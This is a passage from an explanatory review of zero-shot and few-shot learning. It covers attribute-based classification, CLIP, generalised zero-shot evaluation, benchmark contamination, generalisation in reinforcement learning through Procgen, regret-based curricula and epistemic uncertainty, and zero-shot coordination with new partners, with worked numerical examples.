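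To test both methods, Lampert and colleagues assembled Animals with Attributes. The dataset's page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, each kind with values for 85 attributes. Gao reports that the direct method scored 40.5% and the indirect method 27.8% when choosing among ten unseen classes, where guessing would score 10%. An ordinary classifier reached 65.9%. Descriptions of the classes therefore helped considerably, though less than labelled images did.

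### From attribute lists to captions

Attributes are practical for 50 animals but not for ImageNet, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes and no full attribute table. Researchers therefore turned to word vectors, which require only a name for each class. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers.

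Many methods connect images to such descriptions with a compatibility score. In the notation of Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, it is

$$F(x,y)=\theta(x)^{\top}W\,\phi(y),$$

where $\theta(x)$ is a list of numbers describing the image, $\phi(y)$ is the attribute list or word vector of class $y$, and $W$ is a table of weights. Training adjusts $W$ until the correct class usually scores highest for each training image. To add a new class, a user puts its description in place of $\phi(y)$ and leaves $W$ alone.

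This worked poorly at scale. Xian and colleagues trained ten methods on 1,000 ImageNet classes. On 1,509 unseen classes closely related to the training classes, the best method was right 9.3% of the time. On all of the roughly 20,000 remaining classes, it was right 0.96% of the time, nearly 200 times better than guessing but of little practical use.

In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both networks. Earlier methods typically started with both sets of numbers fixed and learned how to connect them, whereas CLIP learns the embeddings and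 the connection together.

As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, training takes a batch of $N$ matched pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives an $N\times N$ table of similarities. The matched pairs lie on the diagonal. If $s_{ij}$ is the (scaled) similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text. In a batch of three, if an image has a similarity of 3 to its own text and 1 to each of the others, the probability is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Training lowers both this loss and the corresponding loss for finding the right image for each text.

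To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a zebra", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The user doesn't have to list attributes or train the model further, and can change the set of classes from one photograph to the next.

CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 trained on. An earlier method that learned from the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photographs had reached only 11.5% on ImageNet without using its labelled examples, according to OpenAI's post about CLIP.

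### When seen and unseen classes compete

Early tests made the task much easier by using only images from unseen classes and letting the classifier choose only among those classes. It never had to distinguish an unseen class, such as zebra, from a seen one, such as horse. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, argued that this is unrealistic because the seen classes are often the most common ones. Their generalised test uses images from both groups, and the classifier chooses among all the classes.

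Accuracy on unseen classes collapsed. On Animals with Attributes, one of the strongest methods fell from 73.4% to 0.4%, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. Its accuracy on seen classes stayed at 81.0%. Chao and colleagues explain that the classifiers for seen classes never had images of unseen classes as negative examples. A horse classifier learns to reject tigers and cows, for example, but is never penalised for accepting a zebra.

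Xian and colleagues ran the generalised test on many more methods. These are four of their results on Animals with Attributes, in per cent. ALE and SJE are compatibility methods, and GFZSL models each class as a normal distribution over image features.

| Method | Unseen classes, no competition | Unseen classes, with competition | Seen classes, with competition | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
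| Direct Attribute Prediction | 44.1 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| ALE | 59.9 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 27.5 |
| SJE | 65.6 | 11.3 | 74.6 | 19.6 |
| GFZSL | 68.3 | 1.8 | 80.3 | 3.5 |

GFZSL was the best of the four on the easier test and nearly useless on the harder one, although only the list of allowed answers had changed, not the model or the images of unseen classes.

The harmonic mean combines accuracy on seen classes, $s$, and on unseen classes, $u$:

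$$H=\frac{2su}{s+u}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has a harmonic mean of 2 × 80 × 20 / (80 + 20) = 32%. Its ordinary average would be 50%, the same as for a model that scored 50% on both. Xian and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it doesn't let a high score on seen classes make up for a very low one on unseen classes.

Chao and colleagues propose a simple correction that subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class. Suppose a zebra photograph scores 0.70 for horse and 0.60 for zebra. With $\gamma=0.2$, the horse score falls to 0.50 and the classifier correctly chooses zebra. But if a horse photograph scores 0.75 for horse and 0.60 for zebra, the classifier now labels it a zebra too. Raising $\gamma$ improves accuracy on unseen classes but lowers it on seen ones. Chao and colleagues plot the two accuracies against each other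 for every value of $\gamma$ and use the area under the curve as the overall score.

*Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) objects that the harmonic mean scores each method at one fixed degree of bias towards seen classes. That degree differs between methods, so the comparison may be unfair. A method with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones might reach 60% and 50% with a better $\gamma$, which would raise its harmonic mean from 32% to about 55%. But anyone who uses the classifier has to choose one $\gamma$, and the best choice depends on how often unseen classes will appear. The area under the curve doesn't reflect the difficulty of making that choice.

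Some methods generate artificial image features for the unseen classes and also train on those. *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning the Seen and Unseen* (2020) reports that this raises accuracy on unseen classes but doesn't remove the bias, because the artificial features don't fully match the real ones. Other methods first decide whether an image belongs to a seen class, often by treating unseen classes as outliers, as *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) describes. This step resembles the detection step in the Monopoly tests, and its results are mixed. When Xian and colleagues added such a detector to one method, its harmonic mean rose from 1.8% to 15.3% on Animals with Attributes but fell from 12.6% to 8.7% on a set of bird photographs.

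### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot learning replaces the description with a handful of labelled images. In an N-way K-shot test, a classifier gets K examples of each of N new classes, then sorts more images, called queries, into those classes. A 5-way 1-shot test has five classes with one example each, so guessing would score 20%. Peng (2020), in *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning*, puts the usual limit at fewer than ten images per class.

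A class's features are hard to estimate reliably from a few examples. If a feature has a standard deviation of 2 within a class, its average over K independent examples has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{K}$, which is 2 for one example, 1 for four and 0.2 for a hundred.

Another difficulty is that many rules fit a small set of images. Suppose all five photographs of zebras show grass and all five of horses show a stable. "Grass means zebra" fits the ten images as well as "stripes mean zebra" does. A thousand photographs would probably include a zebra in a zoo without grass, which would rule out the grass rule. With five, the classifier can prefer stripes only if it already knows something about what tends to distinguish animals.

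Peng describes several ways to give a classifier prior knowledge. A system can generate extra training images, learn from other classes how to measure similarity, or start from weights that need only a little adjustment, as MAML does. Each method narrows the range of rules that the classifier has to consider. These methods typically assume that the new task resembles the old ones. If it doesn't, the prior knowledge may make the results worse.

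Prototypical networks, one of the methods that learn to measure similarity, are simple enough to calculate by hand. A network turns each image into an embedding, and the average of a class's examples becomes its prototype. A query goes to the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose the embeddings have two numbers each, and a 2-way 3-shot test provides these examples:

- **Class A:** (−1, −2), (3, 3) and (4, 2), with a mean of (2, 1).
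- **Class B:** (5, 4), (6, 3) and (7, 5), with a mean of (6, 4).

For a query at (3, 2), the squared distance to A's prototype is (3 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The squared distance to B's is (3 − 6)² + (2 − 4)² = 13. The query therefore goes to A. To turn distances $d_k$ into probabilities, the method uses

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}},$$

which gives A more than 99.99%.

With a single example per class, the answer would depend on which examples happened to be drawn. If A's only example were (−1, −2) and B's were (5, 4), the same query would be at squared distances of 32 from A's example and 8 from B's, so the classifier would assign it to B.

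Averaging the embeddings is simple, so the difficulty is mainly in learning good ones. Training uses the same kind of task as the test. Each round picks a few of the training classes, treats some of their images as the K examples and others as queries, and adjusts the network so that the queries land closer to the right prototype. After many rounds with different classes, the network tends to place images of the same class close together, even when the class is new. Its weights then stay fixed, as a language model's do when it processes examples in its prompt.

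CLIP's text embeddings serve much the same purpose as prototypes, except that they come from a sentence. Chao and colleagues examined how well descriptions can substitute for images. They replaced the attributes and word vectors with visual features typical of each class, as an idealised description. This performed far better than existing methods, which suggests that the descriptions those methods used had limited them considerably.

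### How unseen is an unseen class?

Contaminated tests were a problem in zero-shot learning well before CLIP. Most methods took their image features from a network already trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. Xian and colleagues checked the standard tests and found that six of the ten "unseen" classes in Animals with Attributes were among those 1,000, including the chimpanzee, the giant panda and the leopard. In another dataset, seven of the twelve unseen classes overlapped, including the zebra.

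They then chose new test classes that did not overlap with the 1,000. On Animals with Attributes, ALE's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 59.9%, and that of another method, SAE, fell from 80.6% to 53.0%. Two other findings suggest that these drops came from removing the overlap rather than from the new classes being harder. All the methods had done better on the overlapping classes than on the rest of the old test. On the bird dataset, where only one of 50 test classes had overlapped, the new choice made little difference, with ALE going from 53.2% to 54.9%.

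The same check is much harder for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 common tests appear in five large training sets. They counted an image only if its caption named the concept and a separate model tagged the image with it. In 5% to 36% of pairs, the caption and image had no concept in common, so counting captions alone would have been misleading.

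They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of its frequency $n$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\alpha+\beta\log_{10}n.$$

Each tenfold increase in images of a concept adds about the same number of percentage points, $\beta$. If going from 100 to 1,000 images added ten points, the next ten points would take 10,000 images in total, and the ten after that 100,000. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training data.

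Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do well on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They examined a CLIP model trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the test images had been removed. Performance dropped overall, but the straight line relating it to concept frequency remained. The line also appeared in models trained only on artificial images and captions. These checks don't rule out that rare concepts are harder in themselves. Telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds is difficult for people too, however many photographs they have seen.

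Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the tropical kingbird, the wormsnake and eggnog. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts.

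They conclude that CLIP's results do not amount to zero-shot generalisation. That is right if the term means recognising a class that was absent from training. But their line compares rare concepts with common ones, and a logarithmic scale can't include a count of zero, so the line can't show how well CLIP would do on a concept it had never seen. By 2026, a looser meaning of the term had become normal. *Generative Models* calls CLIP's classification zero-shot because it needs no training data specific to the task, which is true even if CLIP has seen thousands of zebras. The distinction hardly matters to a user who wants zebras labelled, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses CLIP's score to predict how it will do on classes that are missing from the web.

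### When one answer changes the next question

If a classifier calls a zebra a horse, the mistake doesn't change which photograph it sees next. An agent's actions do affect what it sees next, so an early mistake can put it in situations it would never have met if it had acted well.

One wrong action can lower an agent's score far more than one wrong answer lowers a classifier's accuracy. An extreme case is the Prisoner's Dilemma against Grudger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects in every later round. With the default payoffs of Kejriwal and colleagues, an agent that cooperates with Grudger for 100 rounds earns 600 points. If it misjudges its opponent and defects in round 1, it earns 10 points in that round and at most 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of at most 109. That one action lowers its score by more than four-fifths, whereas a classifier with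 one wrong answer out of 100 is still 99% accurate.

After mistakenly defecting in round 1, the agent also can't find out from the rest of the match that Grudger would have kept cooperating.

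## How can an agent be trained to act well in environments it has never met?

An agent that must do well on its first attempt depends on its earlier training, because an early mistake can spoil a whole episode. Kirk and colleagues formalise this problem in a way that covers most of the methods in use.

### Training contexts and test contexts

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and rules that give the reward and the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context $c$, such as a seed or a friction coefficient, which stays constant during an episode but can change between episodes. The context determines everything about the task except which actions are available. For an agent playing against Tit-for-Tat, the default payoffs and the 20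 changed versions that Kejriwal and colleagues tested would be 21 contexts of one such process.

The agent may see all of the context or only part of it. An agent driving a car receives its destination as an input, but it has to infer how slippery the road is from how the car responds.

Researchers choose one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. If $R(\pi,c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, its average over a set $C$ is

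$$R(\pi,C)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c\mid C)}\big[R(\pi,c)\big],$$

where $p(c\mid C)$ is the probability of drawing each context from the set. Zero-shot policy transfer is the problem of finding the policy with the highest $R(\pi,C_{\text{test}})$, given only a limited amount of experience in $C_{\text{train}}$. Scoring covers a single episode, within which the policy can still adapt.

Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons for testing agents zero-shot, with no further training in the new environment. Current methods often learn too slowly or too dangerously to train in the real world. Even an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to behave reasonably well from the start. In high-stakes uses, a policy that never changes needs only one safety audit, whereas every update might require a new one.

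Procgen is the usual example. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it has 16 games, and its generator decides each level's layout and images, and where and when objects appear. Each game is a separate contextual process, with the seed as the context. Researchers still use the standard test, in which an agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on unlimited new ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) is one example.

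### What a generalisation gap leaves out

Many papers report the generalisation gap alongside the test score:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi)=R(\pi,C_{\text{train}})-R(\pi,C_{\text{test}}).$$

A policy that averages 9 points on training levels and 5 on new ones has a gap of 4. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap only as a supplement, because a policy that acts at random scores about the same everywhere and so has a gap close to zero. The gap is still useful to a cautious user, since a small one means that training scores predict test scores well. If algorithm A drops from 10 to 6 on new levels and algorithm B from 5.5 to 5, such a user might prefer B because it is more predictable.

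A large generalisation gap can also mislead. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) ran a random policy on the same levels as trained policies to measure chance performance. The results on Heist after 25 million training steps were as follows.

| | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policies | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random policy | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

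The trained agents showed no measurable skill on new levels. Heist gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the scores mean that the trained policies completed 30% of the new levels and the random policy 32%. The first row alone is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the agents kept a little under half of their skill. Keshari's training settings were not entirely standard, but he notes that the original Procgen experiments, under a somewhat different protocol, also ended near 2 points on new Heist levels.

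A test based on seeds also can't show which kind of novelty caused a failure, because a new seed changes the layout, images and objects all at once. Researchers can choose only how many seeds to use. Environments with adjustable settings allow separate tests of interpolation, combinatorial interpolation (familiar values in a new combination) and extrapolation.

New combinations are especially hard if the settings never varied together in training. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy trained with different frictions at one gravity and different gravities at one friction, which has no chance to learn that both can change at once. They also see no reason to expect an ordinary trained policy to extrapolate correctly to values it has never met. To do so, they think it would need extra knowledge, such as built-in assumptions about what will vary, or a way to adapt during the test.

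### Training on more variety

Domain randomisation draws the settings of the training environment at random from a wide range, in the hope that the range covers the test environment. Engineers use it to train robots in simulation with many different frictions, weights and lighting conditions, so that the real world may be just one more variation. The method assumes that the designers know which settings will differ and roughly by how much. In a version called automatic domain randomisation, the range changes during training according to how well the agent performs.

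More variety also makes learning harder. A car that can't detect ice has to brake the same way on every road, and may brake too gently on dry ones.

Data augmentation changes what the agent sees without changing the environment, for example by recolouring or cropping the images. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this as a way to learn invariances, meaning that the agent learns to ignore changes that don't matter. It therefore assumes that the correct action stays the same when the image changes. Recolouring a wall is usually safe, but mirroring the screen can change the correct action because it swaps left and right.

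Most augmentation methods deal with changes in how an environment looks. Strong augmentation can also disrupt training, because a policy that learns more slowly gathers worse experience to learn from. SECANT, one of the methods that Kirk and colleagues survey, first trains an expert on lightly altered images. A second network then learns to imitate the expert from heavily altered versions of the images.

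Regularisation discourages a network from relying on complicated combinations of features, on the assumption that simpler policies work better in new environments. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training. In experiments on CoinRun, now one of the Procgen games, dropout, data augmentation and several other standard techniques each improved performance, but combining them added little. Kirk and colleagues infer that many of these techniques address similar causes of poor generalisation.

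Some regularisers target a specific shortcut. For example, a policy could memorise that it should jump at step 40 of a certain training level, which is useless on a new level. The IDAAC method penalises the network if its representation reveals how much time has passed. The penalty relies on the designers knowing that time is irrelevant to good play in Procgen. In a game with a countdown, it could remove information that the agent needs.

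### Choosing levels by regret

Randomly generated levels are often too easy or impossible, so an agent may learn nothing from much of its training. Unsupervised environment design treats training as a game between a teacher, which proposes levels, and a student, which plays them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher values all levels equally and so picks at random.

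Choosing the teacher's objective is the difficult part. In this invented example, two driving policies each score up to 10 points on three roads.

| | Dry road | Icy road | Blocked road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Best possible on that road | 10 | 7 | 0 |

If 80% of roads are dry, 10% icy and 10% blocked, the fast policy has the higher average score, 8.0 to 6.3. Training for the average can therefore produce a policy that always fails on ice. A teacher that picks the road with the lowest score, as methods for worst-case robustness do, would choose the blocked road, where both policies score 0 and the student has nothing to learn.

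Regret avoids this problem. It is the difference between the best possible return in a context and the return that the policy gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,c)=R(\pi^*_c,c)-R(\pi,c).$$

Here $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for context $c$. The blocked road has a regret of 0 because nobody could do better. The largest regret is 7 for the fast policy, on ice, and 3 for the cautious one, on dry roads. The student then tries to minimise the largest regret that the teacher can find:

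$$\min_{\pi}\max_{c}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,c).$$

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) restates a guarantee from earlier work. If the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student can solve every solvable level. But the guarantee covers only levels the teacher can build, and training may never reach an equilibrium.

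Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which is what the student is trying to learn. PAIRED trains a second student and estimates regret as the difference between the two students' scores. Prioritized Level Replay stores randomly generated levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. One estimate compares the student's best result on a level with the result it currently expects. If the student has never done well on a hard level, its best result is low, so the estimate is low too.

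A different measure, learnability, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on the level. It is 0.25 for a level the student solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to select training levels. Mead and colleagues object that measuring the success rate takes many more attempts per level than other estimates do.

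The main concern is levels that are both rare and hard. In many of the randomly generated mazes, the agent can walk straight to the goal and ignore the locked door and its key. In a few, the door blocks the way. If these made up one maze in a thousand, a random batch of 100 would have a less than 10% chance of containing any.

One approach trains a generator to build a maze while a student agent explores it, adding only the parts that the student is about to see. The generator can then receive rewards along the way. An ordinary generator gets a single score after building the whole maze, so it is hard to work out which door or wall made the maze difficult. The approach works only if the student sees just part of the maze at a time.

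They also propose a new estimate of regret. Suppose the student's estimated return is 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 after it picks up the key, but it then takes a wrong turn and fails. If both estimates are accurate and the maze involves no chance, a better policy could repeat the steps as far as the key and get 0.8 from there. The regret at the start is therefore at least 0.5, even though the run failed.

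Overconfident expectations would give impossible mazes a high regret score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This also removes solvable levels that are still too hard for the student, which seems at odds with the aim of finding difficult ones. But they report better results than earlier methods, especially in large environments.

### Training inside a learned simulator

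All these methods need a simulator that can produce new levels. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, tried to train agents without one. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels by expert, mediocre and random players. They used the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts the next image from recent images and actions. Other networks predicted the reward and when the episode would end. The agent then trained for 5 million steps using only these predictions.

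Each imagined episode began from a recorded image and lasted between 5 and 22 steps. Half the time, the system chose the starting image and length at random. Otherwise, it replayed a combination on which the agent had recently done better than the agent expected, treating this as a sign that there was more to learn. Mead and colleagues criticise a similar measure because a student tends to do worse than expected on hard levels.

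The table gives average returns on new levels over three training runs. The second column shows the best of six methods that learn directly from recordings. The third shows results for the world model with random starts and lengths only. The last column adds Keshari's random policy for the three games he also tested.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random choice | World model, prioritised choice | Random policy |
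|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 3.28 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 | – |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 | – |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 | – |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 | – |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 3.15 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 | 1.17 |

Güzel and colleagues present world models as the way to generalise from recordings, but when what to practise was chosen at random, the world model did only about as well as the best method without one. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing what to practise. They report a gain of 35% on Maze, though the figures in their table give 25%.

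Their gain on Heist is 38%, one of the largest, but the resulting score of 2.91 is slightly below what a random policy scored in Keshari's tests. The comparison is approximate because the two evaluations may differ, but it suggests that the method did not learn to play new Heist levels. Its results on CoinRun and Miner are well above chance.

### Why a fully visible level can still be uncertain

Most of these methods train the agent to find the best policy for its training levels, in the hope that the policy will also work on new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that finding the best policy for the training levels can be the wrong aim even when the test levels come from the same distribution.

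One example is a guessing game in which an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and tries again with the same picture. The picture fully determines the answer, so the best policy for an agent that knows all the answers is to say the right one.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three agents that had to identify pictures and could guess again after a mistake. The first used a standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, and learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. If that answer was wrong for a new picture, the agent repeated it indefinitely. The second guessed at random after its first mistake, and the third worked down its list of likely answers. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the deep Q-learning agent did worst on new ones.

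Suppose training leaves the agent 80% confident that a picture shows a shirt and 20% confident that it shows a coat, and that an episode stops after 100 guesses.

| Rule | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | −20 |
| Choose at random, with equal chances | −1 |
| Choose at random, saying "shirt" two-thirds of the time | −0.8 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat" | −0.2 |

Always guessing "shirt" would be best if the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification, but it is by far the worst of the four rules when the agent can guess repeatedly. The best rule requires the agent to remember which guesses have failed. Without memory, the best rule is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs. Here $\sqrt{0.8}:\sqrt{0.2}=2:1$, which gives the two-thirds in the table.

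To describe this in general, Ghosh and colleagues consider every environment $M$ that is consistent with the training data $D$. At test time, the agent acts as if someone had drawn one of these environments without telling it which. Its expected test return is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability of each environment given the training data, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's return in environment $M$. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, one in which the agent doesn't see the full state. The hidden part is which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. More training levels would reduce it.

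When an agent is uncertain which environment it is in, its best policy may not be the best one for any single environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so looking through the windows is never the best choice during training. But if it can read the maps of only 80% of new zoos correctly, it should use the windows there.

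Keshari's experiments may show the same problem. A trained policy usually gives a probability for each action, and a tester can either sample actions from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. On new levels of Miner, the same networks averaged 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, while the random policy scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most likely action may keep repeating a failed route, though he did not isolate the cause.

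But randomness isn't always better. On FruitBot, always taking the most likely action scored 25.79, while sampling actions from the policy scored 22.89. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly, because a good policy is random only where it is uncertain. Keshari also inspected twelve published Procgen codebases and found that eleven test on new levels and sample actions there, at least for policies of this kind. In nine of those eleven, the testing code doesn't explicitly set how actions are chosen.

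To obtain randomness where it is needed, Ghosh and colleagues train four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels and penalise them for disagreeing. In each situation, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It therefore acts decisively where the policies agree and more randomly where they disagree. With only two policies, if one gave "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the other gave "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.8, the combined policy would go left with probability 0.9/1.7, or 53%.

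Ghosh and colleagues tested this method, LEEP, on four Procgen games. It scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. They acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation of all the environments that might fit the data.

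### Adapting during the first episode

A policy with memory can reduce its uncertainty about its environment while it acts. Several methods train a network to infer the context from recent experience and pass the result to the policy. In one such method, RMA, a robot trains in simulation with randomised physics and learns to estimate the current conditions from how its body responds. It can then act differently on ice and on gravel, whereas plain domain randomisation would train one behaviour to suit both.

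Other methods, such as RL², do the inference in the network's hidden state. RL² was designed to learn over several episodes, but Kirk and colleagues note that it can often adapt within one.

Memory helps only if the agent can learn its context early in an episode without losing too much in the process. A robot can learn that a floor is slippery from a small slip. An agent that defects once to test Grudger learns what kind of opponent it has, but too late to use the knowledge.

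### What no amount of training can guarantee

Kirk and colleagues expect that no method can improve generalisation everywhere. For example, turning right at every unfamiliar junction helps an agent in mazes where the exit is usually on the right and hurts it equally in their mirror images. Without information about which kind of maze it will face, the agent has no reason to prefer turning right over turning left. All the methods above therefore depend on some assumption about the test environments, even if their designers don't state it.

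Similarity between environments is not always enough for generalisation either. For example, an agent might face locks that each open after a particular sequence of 20 presses on two buttons. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible codes. Any two locks with different codes react identically to all but two of these sequences. If the codes are unrelated, opening many locks in training doesn't help with the next one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. Each press added to the code doubles that number.

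*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proves that learning to do well across a set of environments takes exponentially many samples in the worst case, even if the environments have very similar dynamics and rewards, share an optimal policy, and are each easy to solve separately. The paper also identifies a stricter kind of similarity that makes efficient learning possible. Worst-case proofs use specially constructed environments, so they don't show that ordinary games or robots are this difficult, but they do show that a designer can't rely on similarity alone.

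### When the new element is a partner

An agent may know its environment perfectly and still fail because its partner is new. In one game, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get its points, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Agents often train by self-play, in which they play with copies of themselves. In this game, self-play leads each pair to settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so separate training runs settle on different ones. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average.

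Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well at the first meeting with a partner that trained separately. During training, their method randomly relabels parts of the game that are interchangeable, and does so differently for each player. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big],$$

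where $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $J$ is the return when a player using $\pi$ meets a partner using the relabelled version. Any of the nine equal levers now earns 0.11 on average, because the partner's version of it could be any of the nine. The tenth lever is unique, so relabelling leaves it alone and it earns 0.9. The agent therefore learns to choose it.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by self-play scored close to the maximum with their usual partners but often failed with agents from other training runs, because they had developed private codes. For example, a hint about red might mean "discard your oldest card". The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play can relabel them at random during training, which makes such codes useless.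 Agents trained this way cooperated much better with partners from separate runs.

The method needs someone to specify what is interchangeable, and it works best when the partner has trained in the same way. A human partner hasn't, and may care about distinctions that make no difference under the rules, such as which lever is on the left.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play on a huge number of procedurally generated tasks, including kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. These agents cooperated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents trained with competing methods. This is likely because conventions that training partners develop in one kitchen rarely work in another, so the agents had to learn more general habits of cooperation.

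## How can an agent pursue a goal it was never rewarded for?

An agent may be given a new goal in a familiar environment. For example, a household robot trained in a kitchen may be given a chore there that never came up in training. Zero-shot reinforcement learning prepares an agent for such requests by first having it learn about its environment without rewards, either by exploring it or from recordings. When someone later supplies a reward function, the agent has to produce a good policy for it without further training.

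An agent can pursue a goal it was never rewarded for because a policy's effects don't depend on the reward. A robot that follows a certain route passes through the same rooms whether its owner wants the kitchen cleaned or avoided. The agent can therefore learn in advance what each policy leads to, then calculate each policy's value once it knows the reward.

### Rewards as weighted features

A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a state. For a cleaning robot, one feature might be 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and another might do the same for the living room. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of state $s$, many rewards are weighted sums of them:

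$$r(s)=w^{\top}\phi(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

The weights $w$ define the task. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s,a,\pi\Big].$$

Multiplying these totals by the weights gives the expected return, which researchers call the Q-value:

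$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=w^{\top}\psi^{\pi}(s,a).$$

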